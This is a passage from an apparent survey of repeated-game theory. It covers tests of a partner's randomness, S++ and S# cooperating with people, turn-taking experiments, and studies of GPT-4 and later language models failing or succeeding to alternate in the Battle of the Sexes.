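This is smallest when n grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and the regret then grows at the same rate. For a million rounds, the best choice is about 800 passes, and the regret is about 53,000 points, or 0.05 per round. With a thousand times as many rounds, the total regret is 100 times larger, so the regret per round is ten times smaller.

The players keep learning about (A,A) and (B,B) as they cooperate, without giving up any payoff. But the minimax values also depend on cells they would visit only to learn about them, so some exploration always lowers their payoffs.

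### Testing a partner's randomness

When players follow a rotation such as A, B, B, B, everyone can see who deviates. But the partners who faced a rival firm in the previous section had to choose their projects unpredictably, so one that picks B five times in a row may not have deviated.

Financial auditors and anti-doping authorities similarly can seldom prove an offence from one observation, so they act when the whole record would be too unlikely if no offence had occurred. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid et al., 2026) applies this practice to strategies for repeated games. The players agree on each player's mixed strategy and test whether one another's moves are consistent with it. Once a test fails, they all switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game.

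Suppose the players in the example game agree that each will toss their own fair coin to choose between A and B. The average payoffs are then 2.5 for the row player and 2.25 for the column player. (Taking turns would be better for both, but coin tosses keep the arithmetic short.) While the row player follows the agreement, the column player averages 3.5 from choosing B and only 1 from choosing A, and so would like to choose B more often than agreed.

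One of the tests divides the game into batches of equal length. At the end of each batch, it adds up the differences between how often a player chose each action and how often it should have, and the player fails if the sum reaches a threshold. If a player chose A in 40 of 100 rounds, each action is off by 0.1 and the sum is 0.2. For batches of 100 rounds, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Numbers of As that pass | Chance that an honest player fails | Chance that a player choosing A 30% of the time passes | Column player's gain per round without any risk |
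|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41 to 59 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.225 |
| 0.3 | 36 to 64 | 0.35% | 11.6% | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 31 to 69 | 0.008% | 45% | 0.475 |

A lower threshold catches more cheats but punishes honest players more often. Two honest players can expect a false alarm to end their cooperation after about nine batches with a threshold of 0.2, and after about 142 batches with a threshold of 0.3.

The last column of the table covers a player that does not randomise. It can count its moves, choose A just often enough to pass the test, and choose B in the other rounds. No test of frequencies can catch such a player, but the threshold limits how much it can gain.

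Longer batches reduce both kinds of error. With 1,000 rounds and a threshold of 0.1, an honest player fails about 0.17% of the time, and the risk-free gain is about 0.12. But a column player who always chooses B then goes unpunished for 1,000 rounds. If the punishment is permanent refusal, deterring this player requires a discount factor of about 0.999, compared with 0.99 for batches of 100.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that, with suitable batches and patient players, this strategy is approximately subgame-perfect. After any history that is likely to arise when everyone complies, no deviation gains more than a small amount. A false alarm is certain to happen eventually, but on average it comes late enough to have little effect on payoffs. The batches in the proof are very long. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 1.1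 million rounds per batch, and the game must last at least 178 million rounds on average.

### A test that never resets

The other test in the same paper keeps one running score for the whole game, starting at 1. After each move, the test multiplies the score by the move's probability based on the player's past frequencies, divided by its probability under the agreement. If the player is honest, the score is unlikely ever to become large. With two players and a threshold of 40, the probability of a false alarm over the entire infinite game is at most 5%.

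A column player who always chooses B has a score of 2ⁿ/(n + 1) after n rounds. The score passes 40 in the ninth round, long before a 100-round batch ends.

However, past good behaviour offsets later deviations. If the column player chooses A and B equally often for the first 1,000 rounds, it can then choose B about 125 times in a row before the score reaches 40. The guarantee therefore covers only deviations in which a player uses the same mixed strategy throughout. When only those deviations are considered, the enforcing strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect.

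A program can run both tests. By contrast, earlier work on games with imperfect observation mainly proved that suitable strategies exist, according to Capitaine and colleagues.

### Low regret against partners who respond

Players could also do without an agreed target and each try to keep their own regret low. The usual definition of regret works badly here, because it compares a player's payoffs with what the best single action would have earned against the moves its partner actually made. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma pays 0.6, mutual defection pays 0.2, and defecting against a cooperator pays 1. Two players who use tit-for-tat get 0.6 a round. Constant defection would have earned 1 a round against the same moves, so by this definition each player has a regret of 0.4 a round. But if a player had actually defected constantly, its partner would have defected from the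 second round on, and the player would have earned only 0.2 a round from then on.

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) measure regret by comparing a player's results with those of the best alternative strategy, given how the other players would have reacted to it. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret per round.

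No learner can keep this regret low against every partner. Brafman and Tennenholtz had already described two partners that make it impossible. One cooperates forever if the learner's first move is to cooperate and defects forever otherwise, while the other does the reverse. The learner has to make its first move before it knows which partner it has, and it can't undo the effect of that move later.

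Liu and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the partner's memory is limited. The alternative strategy must also have a limited memory and change slowly. Their main memory condition requires the influence of earlier rounds to fade exponentially. This excludes permanent punishment and even exact tit-for-tat, because no action may have probability 0 after one history and 1 after another. A looser condition allows any fixed length of memory if every action keeps some minimum probability, so tit-for-tat with occasional random moves qualifies.

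The paper's results on equilibria differ in how much they provide:

- If all players achieve low regret over some stretch of rounds, repeating their strategies from that stretch forever gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as deviating strategies change slowly. The paper gives an algorithm for achieving low regret when the other players also change slowly.
- A related measure, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time, leads to an equilibrium that withstands faster-changing deviations as well. The paper has no algorithm that achieves the low regret this result requires.
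- Another algorithm does find an equilibrium that withstands such deviations, but it is a correlated one, in which the players rely on shared random signals. Its error shrinks as T^(−2/7), so reducing the error to a tenth takes about 3,000 times as many iterations.

None of these results determines which equilibrium the players reach. In simulations of the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but hunting hares is safer, minimising the one-round measure could lead players to the better equilibrium. Liu and colleagues leave proofs of such effects to future work. An agent that wants a particular fair division still has to choose and enforce it.

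### Players who see only their neighbours

In a large group, most players may not see a deviation. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who can observe and message only their neighbours in a network. Patient players can enforce every feasible combination of payoffs above the threat point, whatever the stage game, if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. The theorem also requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another. If a single player is the only link between two parts of the network, that player can suppress or falsify news of a deviation.

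In a network that meets this condition, any two players lie on a common ring, so messages can travel between them in two directions. Players who see a deviation report the deviator's name and the round of the deviation. Every message also carries a fresh random number. If a neighbour of the sender knows that the report is false, the neighbour sends that number around the other side of the ring. A distant player who receives the same number from both directions ignores the report. Otherwise, the player believes the report after receiving it enough times.

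If the longest ring has m players, everyone learns the deviator's identity within 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) rounds. This bound is 6 rounds for a ring of four and 120 for a ring of ten. The players hold the deviator to its minimax value for a limited time, then reward those who carried out the punishment.

The reporting protocol is explicit enough to program, except that its random numbers have infinitely many digits. The theorem proves only that the equilibrium exists when the discount factor is high enough. It takes the punishment strategies as given, although these may be too hard to compute when there are three or more players. It allows for only one deviator at a time, but Benso conjectures that a similar protocol could handle several at once in a more densely connected network.

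## People playing with S++ and S#

Most of the programs described so far choose one target and rely on the partner to adapt to it. A person may have a different division in mind, or may not notice that the program has a target. FolkEgal does well against a copy of itself, but Crandall (2014), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, found it ineffective against partners who don't play their part, because it doesn't learn from what they do.

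Crandall's program, S++, computes several targets and learns from experience which ones a partner will accept. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested it with other programs and with people, then built S# (pronounced "S sharp"), a version that also exchanges messages. In their three user studies, 220 participants played 472 repeated games.

### From a payoff table to a list of targets

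Like FolkEgal, S++ finds efficient outcomes by solving a single planner's problem for different weights on the two players' payoffs. Each solution is a candidate target. S++ also adds candidates that alternate between two of these solutions from round to round, but leaves out longer cycles because partners find them hard to work out.

From these candidates, S++ selects up to five:

- the one closest to the egalitarian solution;
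- for each player, the one that pays that player most while giving the other at least its minimax value;
- two more that lie as far as possible from those already selected.

In the example game, the planner's solutions are (A,A) and (B,B), so there are only three candidates: project A in every round for (8,2), project B in every round for (2,4), and strict alternation for (5,3). S++ would use all three. Alternation comes closest to the egalitarian solution because its smaller payoff is 3, compared with 2 for the other two. The egalitarian rotation takes four rounds and the Nash rotation takes six, so both are too long to be candidates.

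In the prisoner's dilemma that Crandall and colleagues used with people, each player gets 60 for mutual cooperation and 20 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 100 and the other player gets 0. The fair target is mutual cooperation. But S++ can also aim to alternate between cooperating and defecting while its partner always cooperates, which averages 80 for S++ and 30 for the partner. A partner who goes along still gets more than the 20 from mutual defection, so S++ can enforce this target with threats. Crandall and colleagues call it bullying when S++ pushes for the larger share, and they describe targets that give both players similar payoffs as fair or cooperative. Another target reverses the roles, with 30 for S++ and 80 for its partner.

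### Punishing a partner and giving up on a target

S++ builds two strategies around each target. One plays its part and punishes a partner who deviates from the target, while the other plays its part whatever the partner does. Three further strategies, one of them a simple learning algorithm, bring the total to 13.

S++ punishes in much the same way as Littman and Stone's algorithm, but it continues until the partner is worse off than if they had not deviated. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects once from mutual cooperation gains 40, and each round of punishment takes 40 away. After one round the partner has only broken even, so S++ punishes for a second round.

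In games with changing states, Crandall made the program more lenient. It punishes a deviation only if it has lowered the program's expected payoff and the round as a whole now looks disappointing. He notes that leniency can sometimes prevent cycles of unnecessary punishment.

What counts as disappointing depends on the aspiration level, a running estimate of the payoff per round that S++ can achieve. After every m rounds, S++ updates it as follows:

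new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those m rounds,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. S++ then considers only strategies that could earn at least the aspiration level, and chooses among them with a rule that looks for a satisfactory payoff instead of the best one.

Suppose λᵐ is 0.9 and the aspiration level in the prisoner's dilemma is 80, so only the bullying target qualifies among those above. If the partner resists by defecting and both players get 20 a round, the aspiration level falls to 74, then 68.6, 63.7 and 59.4. After these four updates, mutual cooperation qualifies too. If the partner kept defecting, the target that gives S++ only 30 would qualify after 18 updates in total. S++ therefore takes much longer to accept an unfair offer than to give up an unfair demand.

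The starting level affects how a game begins. In the version for games with states, Crandall set it to the payoff from the egalitarian solution, so fair and bullying targets both qualify at first. If two such programs played the example game and used alternation as the egalitarian target, the row player would start at 5 and the column player at 3. The row player could then aim for (8,2) or (5,3) and the column player for (2,4) or (5,3), so alternation, which gives (5,3), would be the only target they share.

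### Twenty-five programs

Before testing S++ with people, Crandall and colleagues compared it with 24 other algorithms on the 144 kinds of two-player, two-action game that differ in how the players rank the four outcomes. Each game lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and success in simulated evolution.

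S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length. Godfather had an average rank of about 15, because its fixed strategy works in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full range of games. Algorithms that minimise the usual kind of regret also did poorly.

Bully, the program that demands the outcome best for itself, had the third-best average rank, and in the longest games it tied with S++ for the highest average payoff. Demanding a larger share evidently works against programs that learn to give in. S++ does this too. In Chicken, it forced one learning algorithm to accept the smaller share, but it accepted the smaller share itself against Bully.

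### The first study: no messages

The first user study paired people with S++, with an older learning algorithm and with one another in four games of at least 50 rounds. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) had earlier described an experiment with a matching design. The 58 participants in that experiment were nearly all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. They could see the payoff table and the result of every round, but did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. They earned $5 to $15, depending on their scores.

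Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which each player can insist or yield. A third, Shapley's game, resembles rock, paper, scissors. Players who choose at random in it average 1/3 each, while those who take turns winning average 1/2. The researchers designed the fourth, Chaos, so that the right move would not be obvious.

Across the four games, S++ and a person played the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did no better. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the 2018 paper, reports that S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other.

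The results varied by game. Two copies of S++ clearly outscored pairs of people in the prisoner's dilemma and Chaos. In Chicken, both copies began by trying to bully each other and sometimes needed more than 50 rounds to reach the fair outcome. Pairs of people did not have this problem, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the pairs' payoffs did not consistently rise during a game. Many pairs apparently could not find a compromise within 50 rounds.

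### Adding messages

S# plays exactly like S++ when it can't communicate. When it can, both players choose from a list of preset messages before each round. The messages are cheap talk, meaning they don't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender.

S# generates its messages from the strategy it is following. If it is enforcing a target, it proposes the moves and warns that it will punish a partner who does not follow them. It praises a partner who complies, complains about one who deviates, announces any punishment and says when it has forgiven the partner. If a partner proposes a target that meets S#'s aspiration level, S# considers only strategies that fit the proposal, unless none of them could earn enough. It listens less to partners who break their own proposals, and stops sending messages to those who repeatedly ignore its proposals.

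In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game through an interface that hid their partner's identity. Without messages, people did not often cooperate with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair across the three games. Two copies of S# that could not send messages cooperated about as often as pairs that included a person and could send them. When the two copies could send messages, they cooperated far more consistently. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages, and many could not tell which they had played.

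### Three games, three kinds of target

These results combine games that require different things from a partner. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) includes payoff tables for games with the same three names. The table below shows the targets calculated from those payoffs, with S++'s payoff first.

| Game | Fair target | Bullying target | Minimax value | Most a player can gain by leaving the fair target for one round |
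|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60, 60 | 80, 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Chicken | 84, 84 | 100, 33 | 33 | 16 |
| Alternator Game | 70, 70 | 100, 40 | 31 | 30 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the players reach the fair target by repeating one outcome. In the Alternator Game they have to take turns, as they do in the example game:

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
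| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | 35, 70 | 100, 40 |
| **Row plays B** | 70, 35 | 10, 10 | 45, 30 |
| **Row plays C** | 40, 100 | 30, 45 | 40, 40 |

The best rotation, between (A,Z) and (C,X), gives each player an average of 70. But other ways of playing also give equal payoffs. If both players play safe with C and Z, they get 40 each. If they alternate between the game's two pure one-shot equilibria, (A,Y) and (B,X), they average 52.5 each. Wanting to be fair is therefore not enough to lead players to the best rotation.

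The first round of the best rotation is also hard to interpret. Suppose S++ is the row player and plays A to try to get 100. In the next round it will play A again if it is bullying, or C if it is taking turns, which lets its partner have the 100. The partner can't tell which until the second round, and it can raise its first-round payoff from 40 to 70 by playing Y, which stops the rotation from starting. A message that sets out both rounds removes the ambiguity.

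Chicken has a similar problem, because a player insists both when it punishes its partner and when it bullies. A partner who yields during a punishment gets 33 and the punisher gets 100, the same as under the bullying target. Without a message, the partner may not realise that it is being punished for an earlier deviation and that the fair target is still available.

The pooled results can't show how much these ambiguities mattered. To measure how quickly cooperation began, Crandall and colleagues used 36 pairings for each condition involving people, which is only about a dozen per game if they were spread evenly.

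### Sharing a set of blocks

The Block Game, which has several moves per round, also calls for turn-taking. In each round, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A valid set earns the sum of its numbers, and an invalid set loses points. According to the preprint, the players can settle for 18 points each, or one can collect all the squares for 40 points while the other gets 10. If they alternate who gets the squares between rounds, they average 25 points each, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

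Here too, a player who judges each round separately would regard 18 each as fair and 40 against 10 as unfair. The better target, taking turns to get 40, looks fair only over two rounds. It is also easy to disrupt, because the player due to get 10 can take a block that the other needs. The other player can then retaliate by spoiling the first player's set, so that both lose points.

People played this game with an early version of S# that could send messages but not respond to them. The moves are too complicated to spell out in a set message, so the program described its plans in general terms, such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff", and left the partner to work out the details. S++ did not usually cooperate with people in games of this kind without messages, but the early version of S# earned substantially more with them, and so did people.

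### Why pairs missed the fair target

A pair can fail because one player rejects the target, doesn't recognise it, or leaves it after reaching it. The studies weren't designed to separate these causes, but they provide some evidence on each.

Messages probably helped in large part because people without them often failed to recognise the target. Messages do not change anyone's payoffs, so a person who objected to equal shares would have had little reason to accept them after reading a message. Pairs with messages also reached two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner. Two copies of S++, which start from the same list of targets, did about as well without messages as people did with them.

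Besides identifying a target, messages carry threats and promises, which may make a partner more willing to trust the sender. Because S# responds to proposals, a person could also get it to abandon a bullying target sooner. The version of the program used in the Block Game ignored what people said and still gained from sending messages, so its gains can't have come from adopting its partner's proposals.

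Some people may have rejected bullying targets, but the measure of cooperation doesn't separate refusal from confusion. If S++ demands 100 in Chicken and the person refuses, the round counts as a failure, just as it does when neither player has a plan. S++'s demands can't fully explain the failures, because pairs of people failed just as often.

S# rarely deviated once it and its partner had cooperated for two rounds in a row. Many people did, and they almost always lowered their own payoff by doing so. A sizable share of participants also broke promises made in their messages, whereas S# usually carried out the plans it proposed. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their promises and kept cooperating once both players had started, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. This estimate rests on the strong assumption that all other behaviour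 would have stayed the same. A player who can count on a partner to keep cooperating may be tempted to exploit that partner.

### Limits and later experiments

The studies of people playing with S# covered five games, each with two players who knew all the payoffs. The participants in the final study were volunteers, and everyone had to use set messages, which made proposals easy for the program to read. People in ordinary conversation might be vaguer or more persuasive.

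The final study also provides little evidence about which kind of fairness people accept, because all three of its games are symmetric, so the egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions coincide. In the example game, these solutions give the row player 3.5, 5.6 and 7 respectively. A person who agrees to 60 each in a prisoner's dilemma might refuse one or more of these.

In their follow-up, Oudah and colleagues had 96 volunteers play four games with either S# or a more lenient program. The program's messages were courteous, insulting or purely factual, or it sent none. A program did best, in both earnings and people's opinion of it, if it quickly learned an effective strategy, explained what it was doing and followed Dale Carnegie's advice to give praise and avoid criticism. So the threats and insults in the original S# probably weren't what made its messages work.

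*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) finds that communication sustains cooperation with an AI partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that a single exchange is enough. With communication, people cooperated with the AI no less than with a human partner, although earlier work had reported a lasting "machine penalty". The paper attributes the effect to coordination on the cooperative equilibrium, which fits the view that people in the 2018 studies often failed to recognise the target. But the study did not measure what people expected the AI to do, and the paper names this as a next step.

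Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, replaced human opponents with learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. How much people cooperated depended on which kind of algorithm they faced. A theoretical threshold for when cooperation should arise predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit.

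## Turn-taking between people and with language models

When two players prefer different outcomes, taking turns is often the easiest compromise to reach. *Which Way to Cooperate* mentions film studios and baseball card makers that stagger their new releases, and bidders in experimental auctions who colluded by bidding in turn.

Rotation needs no side payments, because the players trade favours over time instead of paying each other. A partner can recognise it quickly, since after A, B, A the next outcome is easy to guess. A player who accepts a bad turn gets its reward in the next round, so it doesn't have to trust its partner for long.

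### When waiting pays

The standard example is a game called the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Column picks football | Column picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Let h be a player's payoff at its own favourite and l its payoff at its partner's favourite, here 10 and 7. A player who gives way now and alternates from then on can expect a discounted total of

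l + δh + δ²l + δ³h + … = (l + δh)/(1 − δ²).

If the player insists on its favourite instead, the couple spend the evening apart and both get 0. If they then continue the schedule as planned, the player has lost l and gained nothing, so alternating is an equilibrium whenever l ≥ 0, whatever the discount factor. Each turn is already an equilibrium of the single round, so alternating needs no punishment and remains an equilibrium even when the players know which round is the last.

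The condition is stricter if insisting can change the schedule. Suppose the partner would give in for good after one refusal. Refusing then yields 0 now and h in every later round, so waiting is better only if

(l + δh)/(1 − δ²) ≥ δh/(1 − δ), which simplifies to l ≥ δ²h.

With payoffs of 10 and 7, this holds only for δ up to about 0.84. At δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 8.42 a round, while refusing is worth 9 if the partner gives in from then on and only 7.72 if the partner returns to the schedule. Patience therefore makes turn-taking harder to sustain with a partner who gives in, because a patient player will accept losing one round to get its way in all later ones.

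### Deciding who goes first

Two players in identical positions have no basis for deciding who should give way first. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, have both players choose at random between insisting and giving way in each round until one insists while the other gives way. The players alternate from the next round on. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, apply the same strategy to chicken, one version of the prisoner's dilemma, and other games.

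How hard the players compete for the first good turn depends on what follows it. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, calculate this for players who each insist with probability α. Let v be the value of the game before either has given way, and let F and S be the values of alternating for the player who gets the first good turn and the player who gets the second. In equilibrium, insisting and giving way must be equally good:

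v = αδv + (1 − α)F = (1 − α)δv + αS.

If each player gets 30 from their favourite outcome and 10 from the other, and δ = 11/12, each insists on their favourite 57% of the time. They take about two rounds to coordinate, and they average 18.4 a round, close to the 20 they would get by alternating from the start.

Suppose instead that whoever gets the first good turn keeps it forever. By the same method, both players would insist 96% of the time, need about 13 rounds to coordinate, and average just under 10. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind remains under any unequal division, no matter how patient the players are. Players who start in identical positions therefore do best by planning to share equally, even if neither cares about fairness.

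When players discount future payoffs, strict alternation slightly favors whoever goes first, who averages 20.4 here while the other player averages 19.6. The players could narrow the gap by always giving the next good turn to whoever is behind. For very patient players, this rule produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B and never settles into a cycle. No finite automaton can generate it, so Kuzmics and colleagues predicted that people would use simple alternation.

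### Students who had to share unequal prizes

When people play the Battle of the Sexes only once, they can fail to coordinate up to 60% of the time, according to *Normative conflict and history dependence*. They do much better when they play repeatedly.

Kuzmics and colleagues had 62 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology play two-player games of this kind, each in ten matches with randomly chosen partners. A player's favourite outcome paid 30, and the other outcome paid 10 in some sessions and 1 in another. Matches either lasted 20 rounds or had a 1/12 chance of ending after each round.

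In 298 matches, the pair coordinated at least once before the final round. In 81% of these, the players alternated without a mistake from then on, and in 89% they were alternating when the match ended. In one session, the screen showed the gap between the players' running totals to encourage the Thue–Morse sequence, but 74% still alternated perfectly.

With three players, whether groups took turns depended on what the players could see. Another 117 students played games with three prizes, in which everyone got 0 unless each player claimed a different prize. By the end, 5% of groups were rotating the prizes when students saw only their own payoffs, compared with 52% when they could also see each other's moves after first coordinating. When the prizes were 30, 20 and 10, one player in the successful groups kept the 20 while the other two swapped 30 and 10, which gives everyone the same average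 and takes less coordination than rotating all three.

### Teaching a partner to alternate

*Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) studies a game in which, unlike the games so far, a player gains by insisting out of turn. Two people each choose to fish at a good spot worth h or a bad spot worth l, and they split the catch if they choose the same spot. When h is more than twice l, the good spot is the better choice whatever the other person does, so in a single meeting both go there and get h/2 each. Fishermen in Turkey face a similar problem and solve it by taking turns.

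A player who breaks the rotation gets h/2 at once. If both then go to the good spot forever, alternating is an equilibrium only if

(l + δh)/(1 − δ²) ≥ (h/2)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 2l/h.

The experiment involved 192 students at the University of Hong Kong. Each student played seven matches, each with a different partner, and after each round the match continued with a probability of 0.9. Half of the students played a low-conflict version and half played a high-conflict version, in which the good spot was worth more and the bad spot less. The shares of pairs in the table cover only matches of more than four rounds.

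| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Good spot, bad spot | 98, 42 | 120, 20 |
| Each player's payoff if both insist | 49 | 60 |
| Lowest δ for alternating | 1/7 | 2/3 |
| Pairs that alternated | 40% | 19% |
| … when neither player had done so before | 20% | 7% |
| … when one player had | 28% | 24% |
| … when both players had | 100% | 100% |

Pairs that reached the rotation usually did so quickly, in a median of three rounds and a mean of 4.2. Typically one player gave way in the first round and the other did so in the second. Only nine matches reached a rotation and then lost it.

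Cason and colleagues call the player who starts the turn-taking the teacher, because giving way to someone who insists loses that player money in that round. In 42 successful pairs, only one member had taken turns before, and in 29 of those pairs that member was the teacher. Turn-taking therefore spread, and by the last two matches 52% of low-conflict pairs and 24% of high-conflict pairs alternated. Experience may not explain all of the difference, because the players who succeeded early may have been more cooperative or more perceptive to begin with.

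Some teachers had to persist. One alternated for 11 rounds while the partner went to the good spot every time, and the partner began to respond only after the teacher had apparently given up. Whether such persistence is worthwhile depends on the game. A teacher who gives way to a partner who insists loses 7 in the low-conflict game and 40 in the high-conflict game. Given what teachers actually earned, teaching had to succeed 4% of the time to be worthwhile in the low-conflict game, and it succeeded 48% of the time. In the high-conflict game it had to succeed 51% of the time but did so only 32% of the time, so teachers there would on average have earned more by insisting.

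A learner could also pretend not to understand and let the teacher keep giving up earnings. Cason and colleagues found little sign of this, and it wouldn't have helped much. In the low-conflict game, players who never gave way averaged 56.4 a round, compared with 62.6 for those who gave way after learning to take turns. In the high-conflict game, both groups averaged 63.

Lau and Mui's theory correctly predicts more turn-taking in the low-conflict game. But it overestimates how often beginners take turns and underestimates how often experienced pairs do, because it leaves out what players learn from one partner to the next.

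### When the payoffs are unequal

In all these experiments, the players had interchangeable roles, so alternating gave them equal average payoffs and produced the largest total. In the example game, alternating gives average payoffs of (5,3), which are unequal and add up to 8, less than the largest possible total of 10.

The argument that efficient players will plan to share equally no longer applies either, because it relied on the players starting in identical positions.

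Longer rotations are also harder to recognise, which is why S++ leaves them out. A column player who starts the egalitarian rotation with its B rounds behaves for three rounds exactly like one who will never agree to project A. A row player who follows the Nash rotation looks like a bully for five rounds. A partner who loses patience after two or three rounds would punish both by mistake.

*The Courtesy Game* (Heinrich, Meemann and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) reports an experiment with an asymmetric dilemma in which taking turns was efficient. Turn-taking emerged only when the same people stayed together, and then only in a few groups where certain players took the lead.

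Payoffs can also vary from round to round. *It's My Turn . . . Please, After You* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2004) considers games in which two players decide whether to enter, and only the one who values entry more should enter. Each player's value changes every round, and the other player can't see it. Suppose each value is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The player who enters gains 6 on average if the players alternate, but would gain 8 on average if the one with the higher value always entered.

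The players could instead agree to enter only when their own value is 10. This makes some use of what each of them knows, but sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. It is also harder to enforce than alternation, because a player who enters with a value of 2 can claim that it was 10, while the other player can always see an entry out of turn.

### GPT-4 and a partner that alternates

Language models may not take turns in a game, even though their training text presumably describes turn-taking. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models in games of ten rounds. Before each round, a program gave the model the rules and the history of play as text, and the model chose its move by answering with a single letter.

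The models first played one another in 1,224 games covering 144 payoff tables. GPT-4 earned 87% of the maximum in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. These figures exaggerate its difficulty with coordination, because the maximum is what a player would earn by getting its best outcome every time. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a player who alternates perfectly earns only 85% of the maximum.

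A more direct test paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 favoured. GPT-4 chose that option in every round, so the two matched only half the time. It earned 50 points in ten rounds and could have earned 85 by following the pattern. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the units of payment and the cover story, and GPT-4 still didn't alternate. When they gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, it switched to choosing that one every time.

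GPT-4 could predict its partner's pattern of moves, but it didn't use these predictions when it chose its own move. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move during the game, it was correct from the fifth round on, and when they had it observe the same game instead of playing, it was correct from the third.

Asking GPT-4 for the prediction before its move largely solved the problem. With this prompt, which Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought, it alternated from the fifth round on.

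The alternating program never reacted to GPT-4's moves, so the test couldn't show whether insisting would have worked on a partner who gives in. Insisting can be profitable against such a partner, as the calculation at δ = 0.9 showed.

### People playing with GPT-4

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people online, who played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. Their partner was always GPT-4, although they were told that it might be a person. Some played with the ordinary version and the others with the version that predicted their move before choosing its own.

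In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher with the version that predicted first (0.74 in standardised units, 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.15). The two players also chose the same option more often (0.33, from 0.15 to 0.51). In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly (0.24, from 0.05 to 0.42), but people's scores showed no clear change (0.10, from −0.31 to 0.51). People were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human.

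These measures don't show how many pairs took turns. A person who always gives in to GPT-4 coordinates with it perfectly and earns 7 a round, and alternating would raise their earnings to only 8.5.

### Later models

Akata, Schulz and colleagues described GPT-4's failure to alternate in a 2023 preprint, before the finding was formally published. Two studies from 2025 tested newer models in the Battle of the Sexes, with mixed results.

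In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game and GPT-4o did so moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) let models exchange messages, but in English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without them, especially in one-shot games. In the experiments on S#, by contrast, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation. However, the language-model study used a reduced number of runs for this game.

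Neither result shows whether the models learned to take turns, because two agents that always choose the first one's favourite earn the same total as two that alternate, 17 a round with payoffs of 10 and 7. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they don't show whether those models share GPT-4's failure. GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, and a model that reasons in writing before it chooses might predict its partner's move without being asked to. To show whether newer models take turns, a test would need to record whose favourite each pair reached in each round.

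## Which targets people accept from a machine

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues recorded who got the better share in each round as people and a robot divided blocks worth money (*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, 2020). S#, the program from the 2018 user studies, chose the robot's moves. The game has two kinds of fair agreement, and the one that pays more also requires more trust.

### A safe agreement and a better one

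The Block Dilemma is a physical version of the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking blocks to build valid sets of three. A set is valid if its blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or have nothing in common. A player with an invalid set loses a quarter of the sum of the set's numbers.

Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, list the main agreements in an earlier version played for points:

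| Agreement | Points in one round | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns getting the squares | 40 and 10 | 25 each |
| Take turns getting the red blocks | 23 and 17 | 20 each |
| Both collect blocks with nothing in common | 18 and 18 | 18 each |
| One player always gets the red blocks | 23 and 17 | 23 and 17 |
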